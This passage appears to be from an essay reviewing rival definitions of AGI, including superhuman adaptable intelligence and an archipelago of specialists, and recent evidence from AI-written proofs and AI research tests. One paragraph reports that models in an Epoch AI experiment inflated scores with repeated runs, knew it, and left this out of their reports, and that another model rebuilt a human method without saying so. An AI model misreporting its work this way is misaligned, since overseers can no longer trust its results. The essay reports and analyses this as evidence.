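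In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that it is circular to build a system to produce human-sounding language and then treat that language as a sign of intelligence. This objection seriously weakens the evidence from the Turing test, but it is much weaker when something other than a human reader decides whether the answer is right. Salvaggio accepts this for computer code, which either runs or doesn't, and the same should apply to computer-checked proofs.

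### Ten years to master chess

Critics also pointed out that children learn from far less data than language models do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took one year.

This is true of chess. But suppose both players now have to learn shogi for a tournament in a year. Only the fast learner is likely to be ready. The reply therefore works only if general intelligence means being able to perform many tasks, rather than being able to learn them. Chollet would say the faster learner was more intelligent all along.

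Chen and colleagues also answer the objections that models don't set their own goals and have no bodies. They argue that intelligence requires neither, though people usually have both. The Oracle of Delphi, they say, would be intelligent if it always answered correctly, even though it spoke only when asked. They also point out that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent.

Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, thinks that general intelligence may require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, which the oracle never does. He adds that Hawking had a body and goals of his own. Hawking had also moved normally for about twenty years before he became ill, so his case shows that someone can keep their intelligence without movement, but not that they could have acquired it that way. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer a test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak,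 in which a machine must make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Chen and colleagues would presumably say that this tests motor skill, but finding the cups and working out an unfamiliar coffee machine are also cognitive tasks. Their own starting point was a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks people can.

A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) objected that the comparison ignores how much more data, memory and energy models have than any person. The commenter likened it to firing a cannonball, comparing its path with a bird's and announcing that we have achieved flight. The objection matters for efficiency, but the main difference between a cannonball and a bird is that the cannonball can't change course. Whether models can change course is again a question about learning.

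Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus focus their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, on novelty. They say AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, which tests with a fixed set of questions cannot establish. In one comparison, people and models often agreed about the reliability of news sources. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgement, while models still answered confidently. Similar results on ordinary cases can therefore hide differences in harder ones.

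Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that fixed tests are weak evidence of how a system will perform in new situations. Their appeal to Legg and Hutter for the original standard is less convincing. Legg and Hutter's definition sets no pass mark, so we cannot use it to show that a model has fallen short of general intelligence.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's short reply, says that human-level intelligence consists of many interrelated abilities, so the answer to whether AI has it is both yes and no. Chen and colleagues would need to explain why the abilities that models lack matter less than those they have. Their comparison with people helps only partly, because the abilities that most people share, such as remembering last week or finding their way round a kitchen, are among those that models have been worst at.

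### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the Nature commentary as a sign of how confused the term AGI has become. They want to replace it with "superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI). A system has SAI if it can learn to exceed people at any task they can do and also learn useful tasks they cannot do. They propose measuring SAI by how quickly a system acquires new skills.

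They arrive at this by sorting existing definitions along two axes: whether a system must perform tasks or learn them, and which tasks count. Some of the definitions discussed earlier fit the grid roughly as follows, though Legg and Hutter's agents also have to learn in order to score well:

| Which tasks count | The system can do them | The system can learn them |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Legg and Hutter's measure | Hassabis's claim about brains |
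| Anything important | – | SAI |
| Anything people can do | The well-educated adult of Hendrycks and colleagues | Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency |
| Anything important that people can do | OpenAI's charter | – |

Goldfeder and colleagues then judge definitions by three criteria. A definition must be feasible, meaning a system could in theory satisfy it. It must be consistent, so if it claims to be about generality, it must describe something truly general. It must also be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress.

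They find that every definition they examine fails at least one of these. The well-educated adult is inconsistent, because human thought is not general. Chollet's definition is inconsistent too, since he admits that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. The wording of OpenAI's charter appears twice in their table. In one row it is inconsistent, because it covers only economically valuable work, and in the other it is not assessable, because the list of jobs keeps growing. (They note that a definition can fail in several ways and that each row gives only one.)

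### The replacement under its own criteria

SAI isn't feasible if read literally. No system can exceed a person who plays noughts and crosses perfectly, because perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. This is easy to fix by requiring a system only to match people where they already do as well as possible. A harder problem is that Goldfeder and colleagues reject definitions that cover everything computable, because finite energy isn't enough for infinitely many tasks, yet they also call the space of possible skills effectively unbounded. They can answer that a system with SAI spends energy only on the tasks it actually meets. That is a good answer, but anyone who defines AGI as the ability to learn can give it too.

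Under SAI, someone must also decide which tasks are important. The formal definition includes all tasks within the human range but only the useful ones outside it. The abstract limits both groups to useful tasks, so it is unclear whether a system must be able to beat people at memorizing random digits. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they have not defined utility, and mention economic value and social agreement as options. Opinions about importance also change. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy counted number theory among the useless parts of mathematics, but people have used it to encrypt messages since the late 1970s.

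The best reply is that we rarely need an exact boundary. Nearly everyone agrees that curing a disease matters and that learning a table of a million coin tosses does not. Leaving out such random tables removes almost all of the tasks in LeCun's count of what an eye could be asked to recognize. But this reply also works for human-range generality, because if rough agreement is enough to define "important", it should be enough to define "the tasks people can do".

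Which system learns faster depends on the new tasks we choose, although speed seems easier to measure. For example, system A might learn a new card game in 1 hour and a new language in 60, while system B needs 10 hours for the game and 20 for the language.

| System | Card game | Language | Average, one of each | Average, nine games and one language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 60 hours | 30.5 hours | 6.9 hours |
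| B | 10 hours | 20 hours | 15 hours | 11 hours |

B is faster on average if we test one of each, and A is faster if most of the tasks are games. The result also depends on whether we measure speed by time or by amount of practice. AlphaZero overtook the best existing chess program after only about four hours of training, but it played millions of games in that time. A system that already knows Portuguese will seem to learn it instantly, which is why Chollet's formula takes prior knowledge into account.

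Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that tests of performance also require a choice of tasks, and that researchers could publish learning times for several collections of tasks. If one system learned faster on nearly all of them, the choice of collection would hardly matter. Still, learning speed is not a clear metric until someone has chosen the collections.

Goldfeder and colleagues' charge of inconsistency is the weakest part of their proposal. Matching a well-educated adult is a consistent standard, which a system either meets or doesn't. It conflicts with the word "general" only if "general" has to mean unrestricted generality. The same complaint would apply to "adaptable", since no system can adapt to everything. Goldfeder and colleagues evidently mean adaptable within some range, and most people use "general" in the same limited way.

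They answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and that calling people general has led researchers to copy human abilities instead of looking for useful ones that people lack. This is a reasonable argument for choosing another name, but it would be stronger with an example of a project that went wrong because of the word. Their favourite example of a specialized system, the protein structure predictor AlphaFold, came from a company that was trying to build AGI.

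SAI may also be closer to AGI than its name suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues write that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the one that folds our laundry. They expect specialists to perform better because training a single network on several tasks can make it worse at each when the tasks compete for the same capacity. But their definition describes something that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do. The trained systems might be specialists, as AlphaZero's separate networks for chess, shogi and Go were. The learning method that produced them would still have a wider range than any person, and many people would call it general.

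### An archipelago of experts

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, pictures AGI as an archipelago of specialists, a vast collection of systems that each excel at one thing and have few links between them, rather than as a general learner. He is answering David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who say that intelligence means solving many problems with a few deep ideas, as physicists do when they apply one inverse-square law to gravity, light and electric charge. On their view, a huge assembly of calculators would not be intelligent.

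Kilov replies that people rarely meet this standard either. In a 1980 experiment, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. They then asked them how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only 3 of 15 people found it when the story was part of a memory task. In another experiment, everyone found it when told to use the story as a hint.

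Experts have similar trouble outside their specialities. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in *Where's Waldo?* pictures. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, stronger players found it harder to adapt than weaker ones. Kilov concludes that human expertise consists mostly of stored patterns, and that if we call this intelligence in people, we should also call it intelligence in a large enough collection of machines.

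The evidence is good, but it is mainly about how experts perform. Those radiologists and bridge players were once beginners, and the fact that their finished skill is brittle is not evidence against their ability to learn it. The tumour experiment supports this reading, because people who failed to notice the connection could still use it once somebody pointed it out.

Kilov doesn't explain what the archipelago would do with a task that none of its specialists covers, such as the made-up game on a seven-by-seven board. There seem to be three possibilities:

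- It fails. The system is then general only over a fixed list of tasks. A longer list would help less than one might think. If a board game has 20 optional rules, it has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 versions, so a million specialists with one version each would not cover even that game.
- It combines existing specialists, perhaps one that turns written rules into a program and another that searches for good moves. This could work well, but something has to decide which specialists to combine and how, and that is itself a skill that must carry over to new tasks.
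- It trains a new specialist. The part that does the training is then a general learner, and the archipelago is only what it has learned so far.

Kilov could reply that skilled people also fall back on the nearest familiar pattern when they face something new. With enough patterns close together, recalling might become hard to tell apart from learning. He thinks language models already work something like this. On that view, their recent success at newly invented games may be because few games are now far from something they have seen.

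But then the system's generality would depend on how well it handled the spaces between its islands, not on the size of the collection. We could only find that out by giving it tasks nobody had prepared it for.

### Old conjectures and a new training method

Mathematics provided some of the strongest evidence of this kind in the autumn of 2026. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many practical problems, no efficient method can improve even slightly on the standard approximate solutions, unless a great many other problems thought to be hard are easy. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of a conjecture from the late 1970s about the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. Determinants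 of large tables are quick to calculate, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed for permanents grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. All three proofs have versions for the proof checker Lean.

These results go beyond the AI solutions to some of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that Quattrociocchi and colleagues discussed early in the year. They considered those solutions fast recombinations of known techniques, and noted that some of the problems had stayed open only because few people had tried them. Neither is true of the Unique Games Conjecture. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's blog.

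They also count against a prediction by Goldfeder and colleagues, who say that when models generate text piece by piece, their errors grow exponentially with its length. They cite LeCun's formula, in which each step has a probability e of going wrong and the probability that all n steps are right is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.001 and n = 10,000, this is about 1 in 22,000. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't go back and correct them. A single wrong symbol can ruin a long formal proof, but AI systems now produce such proofs because they can check their work and try again.

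*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that gave a very different result. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a way of training language models that would match one in a recent human paper. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

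Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared results after similar amounts of time. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable's method did not improve performance at all. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky results, which can make a useless method look good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The models' reasoning showed that they knew repeating runs would inflate their scores, but Sol's report left the repeated runs out and Fable's barely mentioned them.

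Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but did not fully match its results. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, without saying so. Both having the idea and putting it into practice were therefore difficult.

The experiment covered a single invention, but another test supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

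The contrast with mathematics may be partly due to the models, since the proofs came from newer, unreleased systems, and is probably partly due to the kind of feedback available. Kilov describes a theory that creative breakthroughs come from producing many ideas, with only partial foresight of which will work, and keeping the few that do. A proof checker suits this process very well because it rejects bad proofs quickly and with certainty. Testing a new training method takes hours of computing, and the result depends partly on luck. If this explanation is right, AI should invent most successfully where it can test ideas quickly and reliably, and have more trouble elsewhere for some time.

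### What each proposal makes of the evidence

Chen and colleagues can accept both results. The proofs arguably belong in their third tier, which they thought models had not reached. The failure to reinvent a training method doesn't count against their view, because they never required discoveries, and very few people could have invented the method either.

Ordinary work is a harder test of their view. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met Epoch AI's standard for employees on real tasks from its own work. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of a set of real freelance projects to a standard a client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5% when the test first came out.

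The second figure, 15.8%, is respectable by the standard of what one person can do. The projects come from architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and several other fields, and no freelancer works in all of them. If the projects were spread evenly over seven fields, a professional who could do everything in one and nothing in the others would score 14%. But clients can rely on that professional within one field, and Chen and colleagues ask for depth as well as breadth. Hong's result is also harder to explain this way, because Epoch AI already had people doing that work.

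Goldfeder and colleagues would more simply conclude that the models lack SAI, because inventing training methods is clearly important work that people do and the models could not learn to do better. They would welcome the superhuman ability the proofs show in one field, but would not call it general.

Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction that specialists will beat generalists has done less well so far. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model that mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath and 100% on a test of computer security. OpenAI also describes the model using a computer for game development and electrical engineering. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad system might keep up with specialists if it develops specialized parts. Almost any successful general system could have such parts, so this exception makes the prediction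 very hard to refute. A fairer test would give two systems the same computing and data budgets, train one only on AI research and the other on many subjects, and then ask both to invent a training method that neither had seen.
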